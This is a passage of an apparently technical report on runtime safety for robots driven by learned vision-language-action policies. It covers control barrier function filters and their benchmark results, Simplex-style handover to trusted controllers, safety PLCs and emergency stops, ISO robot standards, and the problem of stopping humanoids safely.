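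The two kinds of check work well in sequence. Fixed rules can refuse forbidden requests almost immediately, leaving the slower model to examine the rest. The model should be able to refuse more requests but not to overrule a refusal by the fixed rules. Otherwise, a persuasive but mistaken judgement could remove a limit that the installer meant to be firm. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tests a review process in which a second stage can reconsider the first stage's refusal but needs the user's explicit confirmation to override it.

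## Correcting motion commands from a learned policy

Refusing a command works less well for a VLA than for a language-model agent, which can try something else on its next turn. A VLA sends a new motion command every few hundredths of a second, and blocking one interrupts a movement that may need only a small correction. Engineers therefore often place a safety filter between the policy and the controller. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such a filter checks each proposed command against defined constraints and modifies or replaces the unsafe ones, even if nothing has raised an alarm.

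### Fixed limits

The simplest filters cap a value. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, capped the joint speeds of a Franka FR3 arm at between 1.25 and 2 radians per second, and also capped acceleration and jerk. A workspace limit keeps the robot's hand inside a box-shaped region, such as the space above a table top.

Limits on force protect people the arm may touch. Römer and colleagues limited the arm's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. When the arm took a block from someone's hand, the limit was 0.265 joules if the hand could move away and 0.014 joules if the arm could trap it. For a fork near the face, where it might hit an eye, the limit was 0.001 joules. If the moving part of the arm had an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits would allow speeds of about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.03 metres per second.

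Fixed limits are easy to verify, and many of them need no camera. But a single speed cap has to suit the most dangerous place the robot can reach, so a robot that must creep beside a wall would also creep across an empty room. A position limit can act too late if the robot reaches the edge at full speed. A speed limit that depends on how much room is left works better.

### Control barrier functions

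A control barrier function, usually written $h$, is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For an obstacle, $h$ can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the robot must keep. The function resembles the STL score for the speed limit near people, but a filter uses it to change commands as well as to detect violations.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. A system that starts in the safe region stays there if $h$ never decreases at the boundary. By itself, that condition would let a robot rush up to the boundary and stop dead. The modern version limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere:

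$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

The gain $\gamma$ sets how cautious the filter is. The robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but the permitted rate shrinks with $h$ and reaches zero at the boundary. If a disturbance pushes the robot across the boundary, $h$ becomes negative and the condition requires the robot to come back. The general definition allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero in place of $\gamma h$.

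Many commands may meet the condition. At every control step, the filter picks the command $u$ that is closest to the policy's request:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

The filter picks the command closest to the request among those that meet the condition, so it passes a request that already meets the condition unchanged. Finding that command is a quadratic program, which a computer can often solve in under a millisecond. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

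### A robot 0.75 m from an obstacle

Suppose a robot is 0.75 m from a fixed obstacle and must keep 0.35 m away, so $h$ is 0.40 m. If the robot approaches at speed $u$, then $h$ falls at the same rate. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$-u \ge -1 \times 0.40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le 0.40 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the policy requests 0.80 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.40, but it leaves a request for 0.30 unchanged. It also leaves any requested sideways movement unchanged, because that doesn't bring the robot closer.

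The speed limit falls as the robot advances. If the policy keeps requesting 0.80 m/s, the margin shrinks to 0.15 m after one second and 0.05 m after two, but never reaches zero. A higher gain makes the filter act later. It begins to slow a request for 0.80 m/s at a margin of 0.80 m with a gain of 1 per second, and at 0.08 m with a gain of 10 per second.

Suppose the robot is already moving at 0.80 metres per second when it detects the obstacle, and each command takes 0.2 seconds to take effect. The robot covers another 0.16 m before it slows, so the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.24 m. The permitted speed at that margin is 0.24 metres per second, so the command for 0.40 is too fast by the time it takes effect. With the low gain, later commands still slow the robot in time. With a gain of 10, the robot would be 0.08 m past the boundary before it began to slow.

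*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by calculating where the robot will be when the new command takes effect. In the example, the filter would predict a margin of 0.24 m and immediately permit 0.24 metres per second. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) applies the same idea to digital controllers, which store the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. The prediction depends on a good estimate of the delay. If the real delay were 0.3 seconds, the margin would be only 0.16 m and the command would again be too fast. Kiss and colleagues therefore make the filter more cautious near the boundary.

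### What the guarantee assumes

Under Ames and colleagues' theorem, a robot that starts safe stays safe if every command meets the condition. The table shows how this guarantee can fail in the example when one of its practical assumptions is wrong.

| Assumption | Possible failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model of motion is correct | The robot rolls forward 0.05 m/s faster than commanded | It settles 5 cm too close, where a reverse command cancels the roll |
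| The obstacle's position is correct | The detector places the obstacle 10 cm too far away | The robot may come within 0.25 m of it |
| The actuators are strong enough | The robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s² | It needs 0.32 m to stop from 0.80 m/s |
| Commands take effect in time | There is a delay of 0.2 s | The robot travels 0.16 m before it slows |

The last two failures are worse together. The robot needs 0.48 m to stop and has only 0.40 m, so even full braking leaves it 8 cm too close. A more realistic barrier function would include the braking distance, so the filter would act earlier.

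Kiss and colleagues point out that a filter may be able to satisfy a safety condition and an actuator limit separately but not together. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designer has to decide in advance what the filter should do.

### Four filters for VLAs

A VLA's action doesn't include the distance to any obstacle, so a filter has to get $h$ from cameras or other sensors. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presented the first such filter, AEGIS. The paper also introduced SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. It has 32 scenarios of 50 episodes each.

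Three filters from 2026 use the same benchmark or extend it. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced KNOWS in June. In September, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) and *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended protection to more of the arm. All four filters leave the VLA unchanged, and the table shows their results with the same VLA, π0.5. In the last two columns, the first figure is without the filter and the second is with it.

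| Filter | Parts protected | Obstacles in the test | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, by Hu and colleagues | Gripper | Stationary | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| KNOWS, by Park and colleagues | Gripper | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Multi-link filter, by Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |
| VLPSA, by Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Stationary | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |

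The rows are not directly comparable because the tests use different definitions of a collision. Agarwal, for example, counts any episode in which the obstacle moves more than a millimetre. Still, each filter prevented more than half, but not all, of the collisions.

### Locating the obstacle

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its surface. The software then fits an ellipsoid around the object, and $h$ is the gap between this ellipsoid and one around the gripper. Solving the optimisation takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

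Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. But AEGIS first discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements, so the ellipsoid may be too small. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to this kind of error, to wrongly identified or located obstacles, and to unprotected parts of the arm.

AEGIS also locates the obstacle only once, at the start. Park and colleagues tested a filter of this type on obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. The filter had exact starting positions from the simulator, but the arm still collided in 71 percent of episodes, almost as often as without a filter.

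KNOWS updates the positions of all objects 20 times a second. To decide which objects are obstacles, it uses one of the VLA's attention heads, which are internal components that weight different parts of the image. Park and colleagues found a head that reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to reach for, and KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle. With stationary obstacles, this method led to collisions in 27 percent of episodes, slightly worse than the 21 percent with exact starting positions.

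Reading the policy's internals takes less than a millisecond, but it makes the filter depend on the model it is supposed to check. If the VLA reaches for a wine glass by mistake, KNOWS may treat the glass as the target and stop protecting it. The filter's calculations also take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, on a workstation where the VLA has its own graphics card. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, that added delay can make a correct intervention useless.

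Agarwal's filter uses a separate model to identify the hazard, then follows it by tracking points in the camera image. Updating every fifth step worked about as well as updating at every step. With moving hazards, the robot collided in 36 percent of episodes under AEGIS and 27 percent under Agarwal's filter. In one of the moving-hazard conditions, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion instead of estimates lowered collisions only from 22 to 18 percent, so better cameras alone would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions.

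Agarwal states that the guarantee does not hold for the working system, partly because the hazard moves between updates, and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. When the optimisation has no solution, Agarwal's filter executes the VLA's original command and logs it, whereas KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Executing the original command is a dangerous default because the optimisation is most likely to have no solution when the arm is already at risk.

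In tests where a person moved a hazard by hand, a real SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

### When the elbow collides

A filter that guides the gripper around one glass can make the robot's elbow hit another. Park and colleagues report occasional collisions of this kind when using KNOWS. The VLA commands only the gripper's motion, and a separate controller calculates the joint movements needed to produce it, so a filter on the VLA's output doesn't control the elbow.

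Agarwal's filter partly solves this by estimating how each gripper command will move the rest of the arm. It places five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, but leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Each ellipsoid adds one condition to the optimisation. With stationary obstacles, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered collisions from 31 to 25 percent.

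VLPSA issues the joint velocities itself, so it can protect the whole arm. It covers the arm's surface with sample points and requires each one to stay clear of obstacles. When the gripper picks up an object, VLPSA adds points around it. Without these extra points, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided collisions fell from 91 to 77 percent.

To calculate $h$, VLPSA builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and solves Poisson's equation on it. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space. With 1 cm cells throughout the workspace, each update took 262 milliseconds, during which an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second would travel 26 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which cuts the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

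The 91 percent comes from a simulator with noise-free measurements. Even there, the filter could not protect against obstacles that the cameras never observed or objects that slipped in the gripper. A real Franka FR3 arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The system can handle obstacles only up to a certain speed, because avoiding a faster one may require the arm to move faster than its motors allow.

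Wilkinson and colleagues also retested AEGIS under their own conditions. AEGIS had three times as many collisions as VLPSA but completed more tasks, 68 percent compared with 56 percent. Both completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, so the better choice depends on whether a collision or an unfinished task does more harm.

### Safety instructions in plain language

The four filters above are built to prevent collisions. In August 2026, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box" (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*). It uses a neural network to estimate whether a proposed command will lead to a violation. If the command scores too poorly, the filter generates alternatives and chooses the acceptable one closest to the original command.

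They tested it in simulation on two robot-arm tasks, placing a block and wiping up dirt. They used 50 scenes per task, first with exact object positions and then with camera images.

| | Block: collisions | Block: success | Wiping: collisions | Wiping: dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Filter with exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Filter with images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

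In the wiping task with images, the filter prevented collisions in only six of the 50 scenes, and the robot did hardly any wiping. Exact positions helped, but collisions remained frequent. With exact positions and a separate filter for each object to avoid, collisions fell to 18 percent of scenes.

The language-conditioned filter was better at choosing between objects. When the instruction named which of three blocks to grasp next, the robot grasped them in the right order in 80 percent of scenes using images. It never did so without the filter, because the researchers always placed a wrong block closest to the gripper.

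A filter like this needs examples of violations to learn from, and Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could label them. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 percent of images in which the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. Two of the others recognised none. The researchers instead labelled the examples using distances taken from the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

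### Freezing and unfamiliar positions

A filter can keep a robot safe but stop it from completing its task. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the goal is directly behind the obstacle. The policy keeps commanding forward motion, and the filter keeps reducing it until the robot is almost stationary 0.35 m from the obstacle. The filter makes the smallest possible change to the command at each step, but it doesn't plan a route around the obstacle.

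Such stopping points can be stable (*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, 2020), meaning that a robot nudged away from one drifts back. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can also make a robot repeat the same loop forever. In simulation, they removed stable stopping points by adjusting the controller and the filter together, but their method applies to simple linear controllers, not to VLAs.

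Learned filters can freeze a robot too. In one experiment from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that intervened only at the last moment kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. A filter that made smoother corrections guided the robot to a safe grasp. On a real robot arm, the smoother filter raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 38 to 80 percent.

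VLPSA made collisions rare, but the completion rate on one group of tasks fell from 50 to 39 percent. Sometimes the VLA tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In other cases, the arm needed a longer detour than the VLA had planned. In Agarwal's stationary tests, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 22 percent.

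Corrections can also move a robot into positions that its policy never encountered in training. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper unusually high to avoid an obstacle, and that the VLA then behaved erratically and did not recover. Corrections can be frequent. Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of all commands.

Römer and colleagues avoid this by changing only the speed. Their filter, PACS, turns each action chunk into a path and slows or stops the arm along it. Before each short movement, it checks that the arm could still stop safely, allowing for everywhere a nearby person could have moved by then.

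PACS was compared with a barrier-function filter on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. Over 30 trials, the arm completed 80 percent of tasks with PACS and 43 percent with the barrier filter. Without any filter, it completed 77 percent but broke the safety limits in every trial. In simulation, the completion rates were 69 percent with PACS and 4 percent with the barrier filter.

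These results are consistent with the higher completion rates with AEGIS. Waiting is a good strategy when the obstacle is a person's hand, which soon moves away, but the arm has to go round a milk carton. PACS would stop in front of the carton and wait indefinitely, and Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. Braking also works well only if the policy still performs well when the arm slows or stops. Römer and colleagues gave their policy no information about speed, so that its inputs would still resemble its training data when the arm was slow or stationary.

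The size of the safety margin involves a similar compromise. A wide margin allows for errors in position and timing but puts more of the workspace out of reach, including places where the robot needs to work. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) varies the margin for a VLA-controlled robot that could bridge both terminals of a battery. It also varies the fallback, which is what the robot does instead of the unsafe movement, and treats both as a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

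## Handing control to a trusted controller and stopping safely

A filter corrects the policy's commands one at a time, but sometimes no small correction is enough and another program has to take over. This trusted controller can do less than the policy, and often can only brake, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. The hard part is deciding when to hand over, because doing it too early causes a false stop, while even a perfect trusted controller can't prevent a collision if it takes over too late.

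### The last safe moment to take over

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha (2001). An unverified controller runs the robot in normal operation; on an AI-driven robot, this would be the policy. A decision module monitors the robot's state and switches to the trusted controller when waiting longer would leave that controller unable to recover. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used the design in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

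*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching condition using two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the robot safe from then on. If a robot is 10 cm from a wall and moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, its state is admissible because it hasn't touched anything, but not recoverable.

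The decision module runs at intervals, so it must allow for whatever the policy might do before the next check. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of recoverable states, $T$ the time between checks and $L$ the fastest rate at which the robot's state $x$ can change. A common rule is to switch when

$$\text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } \mathcal{R} \;\le\; L\,T.$$

As long as the robot stays further inside the set than that, the policy can send any command, so nobody has to verify the neural network.

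*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a method that approximates the recoverable set in advance with an ellipsoid of safe states, which makes the check fast. The ellipsoid may leave out states from which the robot could recover, so the handover can come earlier than necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead calculates, while the vehicle is driving, everywhere it could get to in the near future. The decision module switches if that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. This takes more computing, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes as a drawback on small real-time systems.

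A system can also do without a verified trusted controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks at run time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general principle that the system can always revert to the last backup manoeuvre it found to be safe. The PACS filter for robot arms relies on a similar check. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Proof is still needed, but it must now cover the program that predicts where each manoeuvre would lead.

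### Stopping from 1.5 metres per second

Suppose the trusted controller can only brake. The robot is driving straight at a fixed obstacle at 1.5 metres per second, the brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the sensor measures the distance, and the robot slows by 1.5 metres per second squared. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and braking rate $a$, it needs

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90 \text{ m}.$$

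With a margin of 0.20 m for errors, the decision module should switch when the obstacle is 1.10 m away. The table shows what happens if it switches at that distance and one of the assumptions is wrong.

| Situation | Distance needed | Result of switching at 1.10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 0.90 m | Stops with 20 cm to spare |
| The policy speeds up at 1.5 m/s² during the reaction time | 1.065 m | Stops with 3.5 cm to spare |
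| The reaction takes 0.3 s | 1.20 m | Hits the obstacle at about 0.55 m/s |
| A heavy load cuts braking to 1.0 m/s² | 1.275 m | Hits the obstacle at about 0.59 m/s |

The second row shows why the general rule uses the fastest possible change of state instead of the current speed, since a tenth of a second of acceleration uses up most of the margin. The last row matters for a robot that carries things, because its braking rate depends on the load and the floor. A rate measured with an empty robot on dry concrete would be wrong once the load or floor changed. A monitor as slow as RIPS, which took 0.83 seconds on average to react, would need about 2 m before adding any margin.

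The robot here takes 0.1 seconds to react and a full second to brake. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.76 m in those 1.1 seconds, so the robot has to begin stopping when they are 2.86 m away.

The decision module needs a separate condition for returning control to the policy. Once the robot is standing still 20 cm from the obstacle, its braking distance is zero and its state is recoverable again. If the decision module returned control at that moment, the policy would probably drive forward, and the robot would repeatedly lurch and brake. Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers about this chattering. One remedy is to require more room for returning control than for taking it away. On a robot with a VLA, the decision module should also discard the rest of the old action chunk, because the network computed it for a robot that was still moving.

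### SOTER and Safe-ROS

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and Seshia, 2018) introduced a programming framework that groups each untrusted component with its own trusted alternative and decision module. The framework guarantees that a correctly built group always meets its safety specification. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) connected the framework to ROS and tried it on two examples.

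In one example, a simulated drone visited points in a square room, using a path planner that had no information about the walls. Before each step, the decision module checked the next few points on the route. If any was too close to a wall, the trusted controller flew the drone back to the middle of the room, where the planner could safely resume. Looking two points ahead instead of one kept the drone further from the walls. The module checked only the points, not the lines between them. That is enough in an empty square room, but if there were an obstacle in the middle, the drone could hit it while flying between two safe points.

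The other example had two simulated TurtleBot3 robots and three monitors, for battery charge, the boundary of the permitted area and collisions. Each monitor had a different safe response: drive to the charger, skip to the next destination, or wait for the other robot. These responses can conflict, for example when a robot with a low battery needs to drive to its charger but should also wait for the other robot. Shivakumar and colleagues set the priorities by hand, putting collisions first, then the boundary, then the battery. Their work shows how to build such a system, but they ran both examples only in simulation and report no failure rates.

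Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used a real robot, an AgileX Scout Mini, intended for nuclear inspection. The robot ran ROS 1 and its standard navigation software. A separate program subscribed to the laser scanner and had a single rule, to stop the robot if anything came within 5 cm. When that happened, the program signalled a relay on the velocity topic, and the relay replaced every command with zero.

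The researchers used a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the stop program's internal state indicates that an obstacle is too close, it eventually indicates that the robot has stopped. They used a second tool to prove, on a simplified model of the relay, that the relay passes only zero velocities while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands unchanged.

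These proofs have three limits. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker can't express one. The program also adopts the belief that the robot has stopped as soon as it has sent the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. Finally, the proofs can't show that 5 cm is enough distance to stop. With the reaction time and brakes of the example above, a robot could stop within 5 cm only if it were moving at about 0.27 metres per second or less.

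In simulation, the robot toured three inspection points in a nuclear waste store. The stop program intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software, and it still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, sometimes while it was driving. The robot stopped every time, but they don't report how many times that was. They also note that stopping isn't always safe, since the robot might stop beside a hazard. At a nuclear site, it could be left standing in a radiation field until someone fetches it.

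The stop program and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. The relay also resumes normal forwarding when no new stop signals arrive, so it would do so if the stop program crashed. A safer relay would require a regular all-clear signal and stop the robot when the signal was missing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* likewise notes that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the decision module and the trusted controller both run in every control cycle. *S3A* describes a version that moves them to a dedicated chip, where a crash of the main computer can't stop them. Benjumea and colleagues also intend to eventually separate the stop program from the navigation software, with duplicate sensors.

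### What aviation asks of such a system

Aircraft engineers already have a standard for this design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers "run-time assurance" as an alternative to proving before flight that every component works. It is the second edition of ASTM F3269, which first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom helped write the second edition, explain its draft requirements.

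Their central test is coverage of all the conditions in which the untrusted function will operate, such as its range of speeds. The applicant lists these conditions, and each one needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant has to build it or forbid operation in that condition. By the same test, a delivery robot whose brakes hold on level floors but not on a loading ramp would need another way to stop on the ramp, or would have to stay off it.

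The standard also requires more assurance when a failure of the untrusted function would be more dangerous. If the failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the highest level of aviation assurance. A Python relay on an ordinary computer would not qualify. A manufacturer that meets these requirements can replace the untrusted function with less recertification, which would suit AI policies because developers retrain them often.

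A recovery function can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the one in Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from crashing into the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. Bringing it down is an acceptable safe state only because it flies over unpopulated land. In another of their examples, a learning autopilot has two backups, an automatic one and the human pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. Nagarajan and colleagues give no test results for either example.

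### Stops that don't depend on the AI's computer

SOTER and Safe-ROS are software, and a robot that works near people needs protection that keeps working if that software crashes. Safety-rated functions therefore run on separate hardware, often a safety PLC, which is a small industrial computer with duplicated circuits that check each other. The PLC receives signals from buttons and safety sensors and acts directly on the motor drives. It doesn't take commands from the policy, so it works the same way whether a motor command came from a VLA, a coding agent or an intruder.

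Pressing an emergency stop button triggers one of these functions. The robot's response depends on which kind of stop the manufacturer chose.

| Function | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Prevents the drive from producing any torque | Wheels may coast, and a raised arm may drop unless a mechanical brake holds it |
| Category 0 stop | Removes power at once, often by safe torque off | The same, and the robot can't steer or brake under power |
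| Category 1 stop | Brakes under power, then removes it | Takes longer to remove power and needs working drives |
| Category 2 stop | Brakes and leaves the power on | The robot could start again, so a monitor must confirm that it stays still |

An emergency stop button also depends on a person. If someone takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres before it begins to stop.

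In speed and separation monitoring, safety sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot automatically slows or stops so that it can always come to rest before contact. The calculation is the same as for the approaching pedestrian above. The robot needs 2.86 m of separation at 1.5 m/s, 1.42 m at 0.75 m/s, and 0.74 m at 0.3 m/s. A robot that slows as someone approaches can therefore keep working for longer than one that only stops. Real installations add extra distance to allow for sensor error.

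NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes a related arrangement for an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Fixed cameras monitor the area. The forklift drives at full speed when no one is there, and safety functions engage when someone enters. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. Cameras on the walls can cover places the forklift's own sensors can't, such as the space behind a stack of pallets, but the stop signal then has to reach the forklift over a network.

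### What a performance level promises

Engineers grade safety functions under ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It has five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), each defined by a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For level d, which is common in robotics, the probability is at least one in ten million and less than one in a million, and for level e both limits are ten times lower.

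A dangerous failure means the function would not work if someone needed it. It causes an accident only if someone needs the function before anyone finds the fault. A fleet of 100 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates 500,000 hours a year, so a level d function should fail dangerously less than once every two years across the fleet.

The level applies to one function, not to the whole robot. A stop that meets level d can still begin too late if somebody entered the wrong braking distance. The level also doesn't limit false stops, because they count as failures in the safe direction.

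A neural network that detects people can also cause problems, even on highly reliable hardware. If it missed one person in 10,000 and the robot met ten people an hour, it would miss someone about once in 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the rate of dangerous failures that level d allows. Certifying the computer would not prevent these misses. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* names two principles for ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification now in preparation. One is to measure the performance of AI models, including how well the system detects their failures. The other is to keep monitoring the models after deployment, in case conditions arise that nobody anticipated.

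### The 2025 rules for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the third edition of Part 1, which covers the robot itself. This edition doesn't apply to robots made before it was published. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* notes that both parts are now also European standards.

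An industrial robot must have an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain can trigger automatically. When someone guides the robot at reduced speed with a hand-held control, it may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while that person holds an enabling switch. The standard's previous edition, from 2011, generally required safety controls to meet performance level d. The new edition organises its requirements by safety function, and its binding text now covers work in a space shared with people, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. It also sorts robots into classes, so that a small, slow arm that can exert little force faces lighter requirements than a large one.

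An installer who puts a VLA on a certified arm keeps the arm's stops and limits, as long as the new software can't change their settings. But the arm's certificate does not cover the new application. Whoever does the Part 2 assessment has to assume that the policy may command any movement the arm can perform, because nobody can list in advance what a VLA will do.

AIplusInfo reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and creates a high-risk category for machinery with AI-enabled safety functions. This category applies more directly to AI that protects people, such as a person detector, than to AI that only moves the robot.

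### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

Most of these functions end by removing power, which is safe for an arm with brakes or a robot on four wheels. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so without power it falls, endangering anyone within about its own height. The top of a rigid 1.75 m pole that tips over from rest hits the floor at roughly 7 metres per second. A robot with limp joints would probably crumple rather than topple, but a person underneath would still take much of its weight.

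Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, has described running into this problem. Up to the third generation, Digit's only safety-rated protection was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication with that controller failed, so the safety system had created a new hazard. Stopping when a signal disappears is the right default for a wheeled robot, but not for Digit.

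Agility Robotics responded by moving the safety controller into the robot and changing the kind of stop. In March 2025 it announced a safety PLC with functions at performance level d, an emergency stop button on the robot and a category 1 stop. In this stop, power stays on while Digit comes to a controlled halt, which is meant to keep it from falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit also stops this way if it loses communication. The company uses a safety protocol that runs over EtherCAT, an industrial network, for signals inside the robot.

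A controlled stop only partly solves the problem, because something has to balance the robot until it reaches a stable position. If the balancing software has crashed, the safety PLC can order a stop, but the robot may be unable to carry it out. The PLC's reliability therefore doesn't measure how reliably the robot stays upright. A complete argument that the robot stops safely would also have to cover the balance controller, its sensors, the leg motors and the battery.

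What counts as a safe state also changes. Standing still under power is safe only until the battery runs out. Sitting down is more stable, but it takes time and needs clear floor space. Switching off the arms while the legs keep balancing removes some hazards quickly. Agility's chief executive describes something similar in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, where the robot recognises a person and powers off parts of itself. But an arm that suddenly goes limp shifts the robot's weight, and any box it was carrying may fall. The trusted controller for a humanoid has to do considerably more than brake, which makes it harder to verify.

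### A new humanoid and an unfinished standard

Because of these risks, every Digit that Agility deployed before the fifth generation worked behind physical barriers. In September 2026, the company unveiled the Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits down if necessary. According to the article, legged humanoids are still less predictable than wheeled robots and pose a bigger risk near people.

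The person detection runs on the robot's own NVIDIA IGX Thor safety computer. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that FORT Robotics supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, as well as a system that gives Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide. Deliveries are due to begin in 2027. None of these accounts gives a stopping distance, a rate of missed detections or a rate of falls during emergency stops, and a buyer would need all three to judge whether the barriers can be removed.

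There is also no finished standard to judge it by yet. ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, on legs or on wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 ISO had begun consultation on a committee draft, an early stage with several rounds of comment and voting still to come. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, written by a participant in the working group, mentions a three-year timeline from July 2025, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

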